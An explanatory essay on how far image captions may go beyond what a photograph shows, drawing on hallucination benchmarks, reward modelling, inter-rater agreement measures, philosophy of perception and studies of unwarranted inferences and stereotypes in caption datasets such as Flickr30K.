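# Seeing and inferring in image captions: how far a caption may go beyond the picture, and whether raters agree

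## One photograph and a series of claims about it

An image caption is a short written description of a picture. Editors print captions under news photographs, and blind readers rely on them to learn what an image contains. Computer scientists collect very large numbers of them to train vision-language models, which take in images and produce text about them. These models now write their own captions, often several sentences long, and somebody has to check whether they are right.

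Captions are hard to check because they usually go beyond what is visible. People describing a photograph mention its subjects' jobs, moods and errands, and models that learned from such descriptions do the same. Some of these additions are safe, but others are guesses. How far may a caption go beyond the picture, and would two careful people agree on the limit?

### The bus stop

This section uses an imagined photograph, taken in daylight from across a two-lane street. A pole on the far pavement has a sign with a drawing of a bus and the number 14. Next to the pole is a glass shelter with an empty bench. A woman stands a step outside the shelter, in a dark jacket, matching trousers and plain leather shoes, with a large bag on her shoulder. She is looking up the road, toward the oncoming traffic. No bus is in view. Her face is in profile and too small to show an expression. The picture contains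 no clock, and the timetable on the shelter is too blurred to read.

The table below lists five claims that might appear in a caption of this photograph. A claim is a single statement that a reader can judge on its own. The last column covers what a camera could have recorded from that spot at that moment.

| Claim | What would make it false | Could the photograph show that? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There is a bus stop. | The sign marks a taxi rank, or the whole thing is a film set. | Yes for the taxi rank; no for a convincing set. |
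| 2. A woman is standing at it. | The figure is a shop dummy, or is sitting down, or is well away from the stop. | Yes, in nearly every case. |
| 3. She is waiting for a bus. | She is waiting for a friend's car, or has just got off a bus. | Rarely. A friend's car with its door open for her would count against the claim. |
| 4. She is on her way to work. | She is going home, or to a funeral. | Hardly ever. |
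| 5. She is late. | She has ten minutes in hand, or nobody expects her anywhere. | No. |

To test the third claim, we would mostly need to see what she does in the minutes after the photograph was taken, though asking her would be quicker. If a number 14 pulls in and she doesn't board it, the claim becomes less likely, but she may want a different route. A clock showing seven in the evening would be only weak evidence against the fourth claim, that she is going to work, because some people work nights. The fifth claim depends on both the time of the photograph and the time someone expects her, and a clock in the picture would show only the time of the photograph.

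Claims 4 and 5 gain no support from the fact that the photograph cannot refute them, since it cannot refute the claim that the woman's name is Ruth either. A careful reader wants to know a claim's warrant, which is how much support the picture gives it when combined with ordinary background knowledge. Warrant comes in degrees. Claim 2 has a great deal of it, claim 3 a fair amount, and claim 5 almost none. Warrant is also separate from truth. If the woman is in fact late, a caption writer who said so was right by luck, but the claim was still an unwarranted inference because it went beyond what the picture supports.

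Even the first claim in the table depends on background knowledge. Someone who had never come across public transport would see a pole and a glass box.

### Why someone has to draw a line

An image may warrant a claim to a greater or lesser degree, but the forms on which people judge captions offer only a few choices. Caption writers describe images for a dataset, while raters judge claims written by other people or by models. Both usually follow a guideline, which is the written instructions for the task. The raters' judgments are then used in training data and in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items on which developers compare models.

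For *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), raters marked sentences from model captions as correct, incorrect or unknown, according to whether every detail matched the image. "Unknown" was for sentences that nobody could judge from the image, such as those about an object too small to recognise or the smell of a place. The benchmark excludes these and keeps about 104,000 sentences, of which about 16,800 are incorrect. By these ratings, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, made an error in 6.5 per cent of its sentences, compared with 26.6 per cent for ShareGPT, an older captioning model.

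Raters could disagree about how to mark "she is waiting for a bus" on that form. A strict rater could object that the image shows only a woman standing, while a relaxed one would pass the sentence. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that captions "may look hallucinated to some annotators" and not to others. The effect on a score can be large. Suppose that 5 per cent of GPT-5's sentences, none of them already counted as errors, contained such a claim, and that raters who had been passing these claims began to reject them. The error rate would rise from 6.5 to 11.5 per cent with no change in the model.

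Other researchers reward additions that a strict rater would strike out. Song, Wu and colleagues (2024) based *A Cognitive Evaluation Benchmark of Image Reasoning and Description* on the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing that clinicians use to test patients' language and thinking. Healthy people tend to say that the children in it are stealing cookies while their mother is preoccupied, whereas people with cognitive impairments more often list what is there. For 251 similar storytelling pictures, annotators wrote down the conclusions a viewer should reach and the visible facts that lead to each. One description of a man in a suit and a woman in a dress walking out of a house reads: "They are likely a couple and about to attend a formal event." A model's reasoning score is the share of these conclusions that appear in its description. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, named most of the people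 and objects in that picture but scored zero for reasoning because it left out the relationships and misread what was going on. A model that described the bus stop without mentioning waiting would lose marks on a test like this. Annotators were still told to include what would happen next only if it was very probable.

So even if a developer asks for "accurate" captions, someone still has to decide which claims count as accurate, and guideline writers decide this differently.

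### Two senses of hallucination

The usual word for a bad claim in a model's output is "hallucination", which has two senses. In the narrow sense, it means a statement that the image contradicts. In the wide sense, it means any statement that the image does not support, including one it contradicts. "She is sitting on the bench" is a hallucination in both senses, while "She is late" is one only in the wide sense.

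Both senses come from research on text that compared summaries with the articles they summarised. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses the wide sense, counting a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. It then separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives an example of each. The source article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. Another summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, so a reader who has only the article can neither confirm the statement nor call it wrong.

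The distinction is less clear for pictures. A rater can search an article to check whether it mentions the Chinese trials. A photograph has no sentences to search, so "the source does not mention it" has no exact counterpart, and the rater must instead judge whether the visible facts are enough to support the claim. People can agree on everything visible in the photograph and still disagree about whether it is enough to support claim 3.

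Both senses are in current use. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) defines hallucination as text that is inconsistent with the visual input or with established knowledge of the world, which is close to the narrow sense. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, includes a "No-Contradiction verdict" in its image test, which an answer passes if nothing in it conflicts with the image, common knowledge or a list of facts drawn up by human annotators. "She is late" would pass if the list had nothing about the time. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) uses the wide sense. It has a category for "unsupported inferences about the scene", with examples that include emotions and ongoing actions that are not directly evident. Waiting is an ongoing action, so claim 3 might fall into this category,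 along with claims 4 and 5.

One project can use both senses. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define hallucination as content that is "either unsupported by or contradictory to" the image. Their guideline for human raters uses the wide sense and covers text that is "more specific than it should be". They also had a model do some of the judging, and its prompt opens with the narrow sense, cases where the text "contradicts the image", although a category description further down includes unsupported actions. A human rater and a model judge who each strictly followed the opening definition in their instructions would give different verdicts on "she is late" without either making a mistake.

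### From a rater's mark to a reward model

Raters' marks affect the models mainly through reward models, which developers train on human labels to score outputs. *MSRL* (2026) writes a reward model as a function r(x, y), where x is the input (here an image and a request to describe it) and y is the response. The function returns a single number, which developers use to train another model toward responses that score well, or to filter that model's output.

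Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, built an early reward model for detailed image descriptions. Ten raters marked stretches of text in 16,000 descriptions that a model named InstructBLIP had written of 4,000 photographs. They labelled each stretch accurate, inaccurate, analysis (for interpretation not grounded in the image) or unsure. The researchers then took a copy of InstructBLIP, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a class instead of a word, and trained it to predict the raters' labels. Finally, they had the original model write 16 or 64 descriptions of the same picture and kept the one that the reward model scored as least hallucinated. InstructBLIP is long out of date, but the process shows how a rater's view of claim 3 can change what a model writes.

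More often the labels are preferences, where a rater sees two responses and picks the better. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability that the first response wins, 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first score minus the second. If the reward model gives 1.2 to "a woman stands at a bus stop" and 0.2 to "a woman stands at a bus stop, late for work", then d is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the plain caption is about 73 per cent. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the plain caption and 1.31 if the rater picks the other, and training on either choice raises the chosen caption's score relative to the other's. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning from one prompt to the next, as Li, Fan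 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*.

Li and colleagues also note that preference labels are expensive and can conflict, and they do not use any. They take a caption from the web, change a detail so that a red fence becomes a blue one, and train the reward model to score the original higher. This works well for errors of colour, number or position. It seems less promising for the bus stop, because these edits produce captions that the picture contradicts. Nobody disputes that such captions are wrong, so the edited pairs do not settle whether "waiting for a bus" should pass.

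### How to measure agreement

If the labels carry a judgement of this kind, it matters whether different raters make the same one. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but it flatters them. Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never look at the picture. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Write Ao for the agreement observed and Ae for the agreement that chance alone would give. The coefficient is then

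(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae).

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which it did. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 claims as supported or hallucinated and agree on 85, while chance alone would give 70. The coefficient is (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

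Some versions estimate the 70 from the labels that the raters used. If each rater marks about 82 claims in 100 as "supported", two raters choosing labels at random in those proportions would both say "supported" about 67 times and both say "hallucinated" about 3 times, which makes 70. Cohen's kappa works this way, using each rater's own proportions, while Scott's pi pools them. Other versions, such as the coefficient S, use only the number of labels. With two labels, chance agreement is 0.5 however often the raters used each one, and the same 85 agreements give (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

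In their standard survey of these measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example in which two people agree on 70 of 100 items. S is 0.40, kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341. They also show that a raw percentage can be badly misleading. When 95 per cent of items belong to one category, raters would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, so raters who agree on 90 per cent have done slightly worse than chance.

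Both ways of setting chance have problems. A fixed value can be lowered by adding labels that nobody uses. If a third box is added and neither rater ever ticks it, chance falls to one third and the coefficient for the same 85 agreements rises to 0.775. An estimated value changes with the share of hallucinations in the sample, which makes it hard to compare a batch of good captions with a batch of bad ones. Mickus and colleagues had batches that differed in this way, and to measure agreement on whether a text contains any hallucination, they chose a coefficient that fixes chance by the number of labels.

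Two other common measures are Fleiss' kappa, which extends the calculation to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles missing ratings. Alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement, as 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. With the figures above, this is 1 − 0.15/0.30, or again 0.5. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among the measures, James (2026) warns that scores from different coefficients are not always comparable, and that researchers do not all accept the cut-offs behind verbal grades such as "moderate" and "substantial". A score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient produced it.

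High agreement does not show that the raters are right, either. Artstein and Poesio remark that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. If both raters assume that a woman in office clothes must be commuting, both will pass claim 4 and their agreement coefficient will go up, even though the photograph supports the claim no better than before.

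## What it means to see that something is so

Most people would say they can see that the woman is standing at the bus stop but can only infer that she is late. Philosophers use the term direct perception for knowing something by seeing it, without reasoning from anything else one has seen. If there were a principled boundary between direct perception and inference, caption writers could describe only what they directly perceive, and much of the disagreement about captions would go away. Philosophers have proposed several such boundaries, but they divide the list of claims about the bus stop in very different places.

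### Seeing a thing and seeing a fact

The American philosopher Fred Dretske drew two of the standard distinctions in his book *Seeing and Knowing* (1969). He began with seeing a thing, which requires no beliefs about it. According to *Dretske on seeing*, a post on the PhilPapers forum, the book's test is that the viewer must visually pick the thing out from its immediate surroundings. *The Epistemology of Perception*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone daydreaming while walking along the high street. They must see the bus stops, because they don't walk into them, but they don't see that a stop is blue.

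To see *that* the stop is blue, a person needs the concept of blue and must believe that the stop is blue. The stop must also be blue, because nobody can see that something is so when it isn't. Someone misled by how a thing looks only sees it *as* being some way, as when a straight stick looks bent in water.

If the woman in the photograph is late, everyone who looks at it sees a late woman, but nobody sees that she is late. Alex Byrne makes a similar point in Siegel and Byrne (2015), *Rich or Thin?*, a written debate between two philosophers of perception. He imagines a philosopher riding a hotel lift on her way to a book exhibit, where she plans to kill her publisher. A stranger in the lift can later testify that he saw her going to the exhibit, although he did not know then where she was going.

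"Seeing that" is therefore an awkward standard for raters. To decide whether a viewer sees that the woman is waiting, a rater would first have to know whether she is waiting, and the rater has only the picture. Raters can more easily judge whether the picture warrants the claim, because a warranted claim can still be false.

Dretske also distinguishes learning a fact by seeing the thing it concerns from learning it by seeing something else. A driver sees that the car ahead is red by looking at the car, but sees that the petrol is low by looking at a gauge. Dretske later called the second case displaced perception, and notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote his 1994 formula: "We learn that k is F by perceiving that h is G." A viewer of the photograph learns from seeing the woman that she is standing, and from seeing the light on the street that the sun is up.

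It is better to count the people and objects in a photograph as things the viewer sees. On a strict reading, the viewer sees only a print or a screen, so everything in a caption is displaced and the distinction is useless here. Even on the looser reading, the distinction doesn't separate safe claims from risky ones, because the claims that the woman is standing, waiting for a bus, going to work or late are all about someone the viewer sees.

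Dretske's book adds a more important condition. Someone who sees that a thing has a property, by looking at it, must be in circumstances where it would not look the way it does unless it had the property. The woman would hardly look as she does unless she were standing. But she would look just the same if she were waiting for a friend's car, so an ordinary viewer can't see that she is waiting for a bus. Now suppose that the street is closed to private cars and the viewer knows it. This rules out the friend's car, so the viewer is closer to seeing that she is waiting for a bus, although the photograph hasn't changed.

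### Pine trees, teacups and bus stops

Dretske's conditions are about knowledge, whereas Siegel and Byrne debate which properties things can look to have in visual experience. On the thin view, visual experience presents only properties such as colour, shape, texture, position, lighting and motion. On the rich view, it can also present kinds, such as being a pine tree, as well as causes, emotions and opportunities for action. *The Contents of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places Dretske among the defenders of the thin view. He can hold that view and still say that people see that there is a bus stop, because recognition supplies what the colours and shapes leave out.

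A caption writer who described only thin properties could not mention a bus stop or a woman, or write that a knife is cutting a loaf. Siegel uses the knife and loaf as an example of what the thin view struggles to explain. If experience presented only the movements of the knife and the bread, it would leave open whether the parting bread was moving the knife. But to most people it plainly looks as if the knife is doing the cutting.

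Introspection doesn't settle the dispute. *How Can We Discover the Contents of Experience?* (Siegel, 2007) uses the example of a bowl of expertly made wax fruit. A viewer's experience might present cherries, in which case it is an illusion, or it might present only red, round shapes, in which case it is accurate and the mistake lies in the belief that follows. Both descriptions seem to fit, and careful attention to the experience doesn't favour either. A caption writer who asks "do I see this, or am I inferring it?" may have the same difficulty.

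Siegel's main argument compares two experiences instead. Someone looks at a pine tree, learns over time to recognise pines, and then looks again. Nanay (2011), in *Do We See Apples as Edible?*, sets out the argument in premises that come to this:

1. The person's overall experience of looking at the tree is different after the learning.
2. If the overall experience is different, the visual part of it is different.
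3. If the visual part is different, it presents different properties.
4. If it presents different properties, the difference is in the kinds it presents, such as being a pine tree.

It follows that people can perceive kinds. Each premise has met an objection.

*The overall experience changes.* One could reply that the learner has gained a belief and that the tree looks the same as before. Speaks (2006), in *Which properties can be part of the content of experience?*, discusses a similar argument, which Siegel derived from remarks by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. When someone is told that a tree is a eucalyptus, it looks no different from a moment before. But as Speaks notes, this covers only one case, and being told a name is unlike months of practice. Siegel needs only one good example of a change, and Speaks finds it implausible that there are none.

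*The change is visual.* A critic might object that the change is only in the accompanying thought, "that's a pine". Siegel answers that the tree would still look different to someone who knew it was an illusion and so did not judge that a pine was there. The critic could reply that this viewer still entertains the thought without believing it. Siegel says the difference can occur without any such thought. Speaks finds this plausible but asks whether she has argued for it.

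*A visual change means a change in the properties presented.* One objection to this premise is that the trained viewer might only have a feeling of familiarity, which changes what the experience is like without presenting the tree as being any particular way. Siegel replies that such a feeling always presents something as familiar. That answers the objection to the premise, but a tree can look familiar without looking like a pine.

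*The change is in the kinds presented.* This is the weakest premise, because a change in thin properties might explain the contrast just as well. Byrne replaces the pine with a teacup. Someone who has learned to recognise teacups may now perceive a distinctive overall shape, which nearly all recognisable teacups have and few other things do. A rock could have that shape by chance, so having the shape is not the same as being a teacup. He also cites greebles, which psychologists invented for recognition experiments. A greeble is only an arrangement of certain shapes, so if greebles come to look different with practice, shape alone explains the change, and it may also be enough to explain the change with teacups.

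Siegel's counterexample is a friend whose face contorts oddly when he is in doubt. Once you learn what the expression means, his face may look different to you, though it seems unlikely that you now perceive new shapes in it. Nanay replies that you may be attending to different shapes, such as the wrinkles on the forehead or the slightly raised eyebrows, and that attention can greatly alter what people experience. In one experiment, most viewers who were counting passes in a ball game failed to notice a man in a gorilla suit walking through it. Speaks thinks written text would be a better example for Siegel, since a person can study every letter of a foreign script before learning to read it.

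Byrne doubts that the friend's face would look different. Knowing what it means could change how it looks only if beliefs altered the visual system's output, and he finds the evidence for that poor. One early experiment seemed to show that people see a lip-shaped cut-out as redder because they know that lips are red, but a later study did not reproduce the effect. Siegel replies that Byrne leaves out much vision research in which memory and past experience shape what people see.

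Thin properties and attention can explain the pine tree example, so the contrast argument doesn't prove the rich view. That doesn't establish the thin view either. Nanay rejects Siegel's argument but believes that we perceive some objects as edible or climbable. According to the philosopher Sacchi, most opponents of the rich view now accept that perception can represent more than thin properties, but none accepts that this enriches what the experience is like.

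The outcome matters less for captions than one might expect, because the two sides agree about the clearest cases. Byrne imagines a visitor who notices a piece of fruit on Siegel's desk and believes that it is round and green, that it is an apple, that one could eat it, and that Siegel likes apples. Both philosophers accept that visual experience presents the apple as green and round, and both deny that it presents Siegel's liking for apples. They disagree only about the beliefs in between. In the bus stop example, they could disagree about "there is a bus stop", but neither would say that visual experience presents the woman as late.

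### Can anyone see that she is waiting?

Waiting is harder to classify because it depends partly on what the woman has in mind. According to the two leading accounts of how people understand each other, perception alone does not reveal such things. In one account, people apply a rough theory of how minds work, and in the other, they simulate the other person's state in their own mind. Gallagher (2008), in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, argues instead that people often directly perceive another person's intentions and feelings.

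Spaulding, in *On Whether We Can See Intentions*, objects that this view relies on an ambiguity in the word "intention", and that without it the view is either banal or highly implausible. One sense of the word might be the purpose visible in a movement, as when someone is plainly reaching for a cup and not just swinging an arm. Another might be a plan, such as that of a person at the bus stop who means to take the number 14 into town. Few people would deny that we can see the purpose in a reach, but a plan to take the number 14 has no distinctive appearance.

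"She is waiting for a bus" combines the two. A defender of direct perception can fairly say that her stance and her gaze up the road are part of what waiting is, not just evidence of something hidden. But nothing in her body shows that she is waiting for a bus. If the photograph were cropped to remove the sign and the shelter, she would still look like someone waiting, but it could be for a taxi or a parade. The viewer infers the bus from the sign and from what they know about signs like it. So even if Gallagher is right about intentions, the claim a caption writer is most likely to make goes beyond what anyone could see in her.

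A photograph is also a poor place to look for direct perception of purpose, because the best experimental evidence comes from movement. Byrne describes displays in which small shapes and a disc move at random. Viewers have a strong impression that the shapes are chasing the disc when the shapes point toward it, but not when they point sideways. Nothing is chasing anything in either display. Byrne thinks there is good reason to believe the impression is perceptual, and if it is, people can perceive a purpose that isn't there. A viewer of the bus stop has less to go on than these viewers, since a single frame cannot show whether the woman has stopped or is walking past.

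The philosopher Charles Travis denies that an experience comes with any one interpretation. In his example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you see Sid and Pia touch hands at the dinner table, and you may take them to be having an affair. If they are not, the error is in your interpretation, not in what you saw. On this view, a caption that says "waiting" reports how its writer interpreted the scene.

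### The film-set replica

The strictest standard for a caption comes from the formal semantics of pictures, a branch of linguistics and philosophy that treats a picture's content much as logicians treat the meaning of a sentence. Gabriel Greenberg and Dorit Abusch are among those who developed it. As *Possible worlds semantics for pictures* explains, the method is geometric. Let w be a complete situation at a moment, and v a viewpoint, meaning the position and direction of a camera. Fixed rules of projection then yield a picture, π(w, v). To find the content of a given picture p, run the projection backwards and collect every situation and viewpoint that would have produced it:

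C(p) = {(w, v) : π(w, v) = p}.

The picture guarantees a claim only if the claim is true in every member of C(p).

"She is late" fails because a punctual woman would give the same picture. "There is a bus stop" also fails. Suppose a film crew has built a replica on a street where no bus has ever run, with the same pole, sign and shelter in the same places. The same light reaches the camera from every direction, so the projection gives the same picture. The situation with the replica therefore belongs to C(p), but it contains no bus stop.

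"A woman is standing" fails the standard because a good shop dummy could look the same in the picture. Even claims about shape and distance fail, since a small shelter close to the camera can have the same outline as a large one farther away, and the whole street could be a painted backdrop. The standard therefore excludes properties that even the thin view counts as visible. It leaves only facts about the light arriving at a point, which nobody wants in a caption.

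This suggests an argument that every caption is equally inferential. Seeing that something is so requires a guarantee that it is so, and a picture guarantees nothing that anyone would put in a caption. So every claim in a caption is an inference, and "there is a bus stop" is as much an inference as "she is late".

The premise about pictures is true, but the premise that seeing requires a guarantee is false. A man standing on the pavement in front of the stop has no guarantee either, since the replica would look the same to him. If that means he cannot see that there is a bus stop, then nobody ever sees that anything is so, and requiring a guarantee doesn't help us tell seeing from inferring. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, concedes to the sceptic that perception never gives us certain knowledge of our surroundings and that further information could always overturn what it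 supports, but he maintains that perception still justifies our beliefs.

Dretske's work suggests requiring instead only that the viewer be able to rule out the relevant alternatives. In *Epistemic Operators* (1970, reprinted 2016), Dretske explains that an alternative is relevant if it might have come about in the existing circumstances had the actual state of affairs not. Had there been no bus stop on this street, there would probably have been an empty stretch of pavement, not a plywood copy of a bus stop. Had the woman not been waiting for a bus, she might well have been waiting for a lift. A plywood bus stop and a woman waiting for a lift are both compatible with every detail of the photograph, but only the second is a relevant alternative.

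Dretske also accepted that a person can see that something is so without checking by eye everything it implies. Someone who tasted the wine at dinner can later look at the bottle and see that some wine is left, although they could not tell wine from coloured water by looking.

The drawback of this approach is that the relevant alternatives depend on the surroundings. Goldman (1976) describes Henry, who is driving through the country and correctly identifies a barn. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. They are no longer willing to say so once they learn that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look real from the road, even though Henry was looking at a real barn. Similarly, the replica becomes relevant if the photograph comes from a studio backlot. In a stock-photo library, where models pose for the camera, the woman may well be only pretending to wait. Caption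 writers often don't know where a picture came from, so they may not know which alternatives to rule out.

Even if every claim without a guarantee counts as an inference, captions can still be inferential to different degrees, because some claims are much less certain than others. With the same photograph, "there is a bus stop" would be false only if someone had built a fake one, while "she is late" would be false if the woman had left home on time.

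### Two kinds of immediacy

When people say they "just see" that the woman is waiting, they usually mean that they were not aware of any reasoning. This is psychological immediacy. A belief has justificatory immediacy if its justification doesn't rest on the justification of any other belief. Pryor holds that perception provides this second kind. When it visually seems to someone that a thing is so, they have some justification for believing it that doesn't depend on their reasons for believing anything else. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars denied that any knowledge is independent in this way. He thought that knowing something means being able to give reasons for it, even if the reasons are only that the light is good and one's eyes are working.

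A belief can be psychologically immediate, meaning that the person didn't reach it by reasoning, and still have little justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Dave, a football supporter who sees every tackle on a West Ham player as a foul. He doesn't reason his way to this belief, but he is often wrong and is right only by luck, so the belief is unjustified even when it is true.

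"She is waiting for a bus" may strike a commuter just as quickly as "a woman is standing", but it depends on more background beliefs. A visitor from a place where buses have no fixed stops might take the sign for an advertisement. She would have as much reason as the commuter to believe that a woman is standing there, but much less reason to believe that the woman is waiting for a bus, because she lacks the belief that connects the sign with waiting. Whether "there is a bus stop" also depends on a background belief is tied to the dispute between Siegel and Byrne. If visual experience can present something as a bus stop, then on Pryor's account the belief may be immediately justified. If it presents only shapes and colours, the justification depends partly on another belief, that things with this shape are bus stops.

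An expert may see at once what a novice has to work out. A driver on the number 14 has approached thousands of people at stops and seen whether each one got on. She may recognise an intending passenger at a glance, while a new driver has to consider the bag, the gaze and the distance from the kerb. Unlike Dave's, her snap judgments have a record of being right. On one theory of knowledge, that of the philosopher David Armstrong, this is what counts. He compared a perceiver to a thermometer, which gives knowledge because its reading depends in a lawlike way on the temperature.

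Experts can still be fooled. Byrne imagines a connoisseur who confidently declares a fake Royal Albert teacup genuine, and notes that the error might lie in the connoisseur's vision or in a later judgment. The driver's skill also comes from a moving scene, so she may have less of an advantage with one still frame. But if she and a new driver both looked at the photograph, she could truthfully say that she saw the woman was waiting for a bus, and the new driver could truthfully say that he had worked it out. They would then disagree about whether the claim was seen or inferred, even though they agreed about everything in the photograph and about how likely the claim was to be true.

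## What captions add to what is visible

Caption writers often mention things the picture doesn't show. Researchers who have read through large caption datasets have found jobs, family ties, motives and whole conversations in descriptions of photographs that show none of these. Some additions are guesses about what a person is trying to do, others are guesses about who the person is, and checking each kind takes different evidence.

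### "The image alone"

In the early 2010s, researchers needed many pictures paired with sentences to teach computers which words go with which sights. The web was already full of captioned photographs, but Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013), in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, found most of the captions unsuitable. They used a collection that another team had gathered from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, which includes captions such as "I don't chew up the couch and pee in the kitchen mama!" Of a random 100 captions they checked, 67 gave information that nobody could get from the picture, such as the names of people and places. Another 23 covered only a small detail or made a passing comment.

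Hodosh and colleagues trace this to two of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation: be relevant, and tell people as much as they need to know but no more. People who post a photograph expect others to look at it, so they write about what it doesn't show.

The researchers wanted "conceptual" captions, which identify the people, objects, scene and events in a picture, rather than "non-visual" ones, which supply background such as where or when the picture was taken. They paid online crowd workers, who knew nothing about the context of the pictures, to write five captions for each of 8,092 photographs. The researchers believed this gave them captions that "focus only on the information that can be obtained from the image alone".

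This reasoning has a gap, because people who know nothing about the background of a photograph can't report it but can still guess. One of the paper's own sample captions seems to contain a guess. Five people described a cyclist jumping off a ramp, and one of them wrote that the jump was "part of a competition", which the other four don't mention.

### The boss and the employee

Nobody had tested the assumption when van Miltenburg (2016) looked through a larger dataset of the same design in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*. The dataset has more than 30,000 photographs, each with five captions. Image 8063007 shows a man and a woman. One writer described only what is visible, a blond girl and a bald man with crossed arms standing indoors and looking at each other. Another wrote, "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture." A third described a manager talking to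 an employee about job performance, and a fourth described a "hot, blond girl" whose boss is criticising her. The fifth described the pair as Sonic employees talking about work, presumably meaning the American chain of drive-in restaurants. None of the writers mentioned the two soap dispensers in the picture.

Van Miltenburg counts four of the five captions as containing information that cannot have come from the image alone. The caption about scolding makes at least four claims beyond the presence of two people: the woman is a worker, the man is her boss, he is talking to her, and he is telling her off. The first two are easy to miss because they are expressed only by nouns, while the sentence seems to be about the scolding.

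The writer of the Sonic caption may have had a visible clue, such as a uniform or a logo, since the name of one particular chain would be hard to guess without one. If so, the picture supports "employees" better than "boss".

An earlier team had noticed that some crowd workers speculate, and thought this made captions less consistent. Van Miltenburg worries instead that writers will speculate in the same way. Two of the five writers described the man as the woman's boss and none described her as his, which fits the stereotype that men manage women. If most writers share that stereotype, their captions will agree but be wrong.

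### Six kinds of addition

Van Miltenburg calls such additions unwarranted inferences and sorts them into six categories. The first three columns of the table follow the paper's categories and examples, and the last column gives the kind of evidence that would settle each claim.

| Category | What the picture shows | What a writer added | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | A man and a woman facing each other | He is scolding her. | Hearing what he says |
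| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person | The person is African-American. | Asking the person |
| Event | People sitting in a gym | They are watching a game. | A wider photograph |
| Goal | A man fastening a climbing harness | He is doing it to have some fun. | Asking him |
| Relation | Older people with children around them | They are the children's parents. | Asking the family |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop | He is a graphic designer. | Asking him or his employer |

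Recording more of the scene could show only some of these details. A photographer who stepped back might have caught the basketball court, and a video with sound might have caught the scolding. But even a whole afternoon of footage might not show whether the man holding the child is the father or an uncle, since the two can look the same from every angle.

The categories also overlap. "Her boss" describes both the man's status and his relation to the woman. Goals can also be much more elaborate than having fun. From a picture of a dancing woman, one writer seems to have concluded that a school was holding a special event to teach Americans about other cultures' parties, though the sentence is hard to follow.

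The paper doesn't give a rate for these additions. Van Miltenburg built a viewer that shows each photograph with its captions, and looked through a subset of the dataset until patterns emerged. The examples leave little doubt that people add such things to captions, but this method cannot show whether one caption in five contains an unwarranted inference or one in fifty, or whether guesses about relations outnumber guesses about goals.

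Face2Text is a separate dataset of descriptions of human faces, and its creators annotated part of it. *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) reports that 85 per cent of the annotated descriptions mentioned physical features, 44 per cent emotions and 46 per cent properties that the writer had inferred. The 46 per cent cannot be assumed to hold for Flickr30K, because writers who have only a face to describe soon run out of visible facts. Some of the inferred properties may also have had good support.

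Expectations can also shape captions that make no unsupported claims. One Flickr30K writer noted that a little boy was eating pie without utensils. Anyone can check this against the picture, but only someone who expects people to eat pie with a fork would think to mention it. Van Miltenburg found a more serious case by going through all 697 photographs whose captions contain the word "baby". Writers marked the baby as white in 5 of the 504 pictures of white babies (about 1 per cent), but gave an ethnic label in 3 of the 66 pictures of Asian babies (about 5 per cent) and 4 of the 36 pictures of black babies (about 11 per cent). The numbers are small, and some of the labels in the pictures of Asian babies described the mother. Still, a rater who checked these captions one claim at a time might pass them all, because the bias lies in which true things the writers chose to mention.

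### Writing for nobody in particular

Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, found unwarranted inferences throughout Dutch and German captions, so the habit is not limited to Americans. They compared English, German and Dutch captions of 1,014 Flickr30K photographs, with 5,070 captions in each language. Writers often assumed that a woman with an infant was its mother, and writers in all three languages suggested that an older woman in one picture was the grandmother. One German writer described two airline stewards in trouser suits as well-dressed lesbians. Like the earlier study, this one gives no overall rate of unwarranted inferences, and the researchers point out that three Germanic languages from Western countries cannot represent everyone.

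Some writers were more careful. One German writer described a crowd watching an event that is "not shown in the picture". The people who wrote about the gym could have said that instead of "a game".

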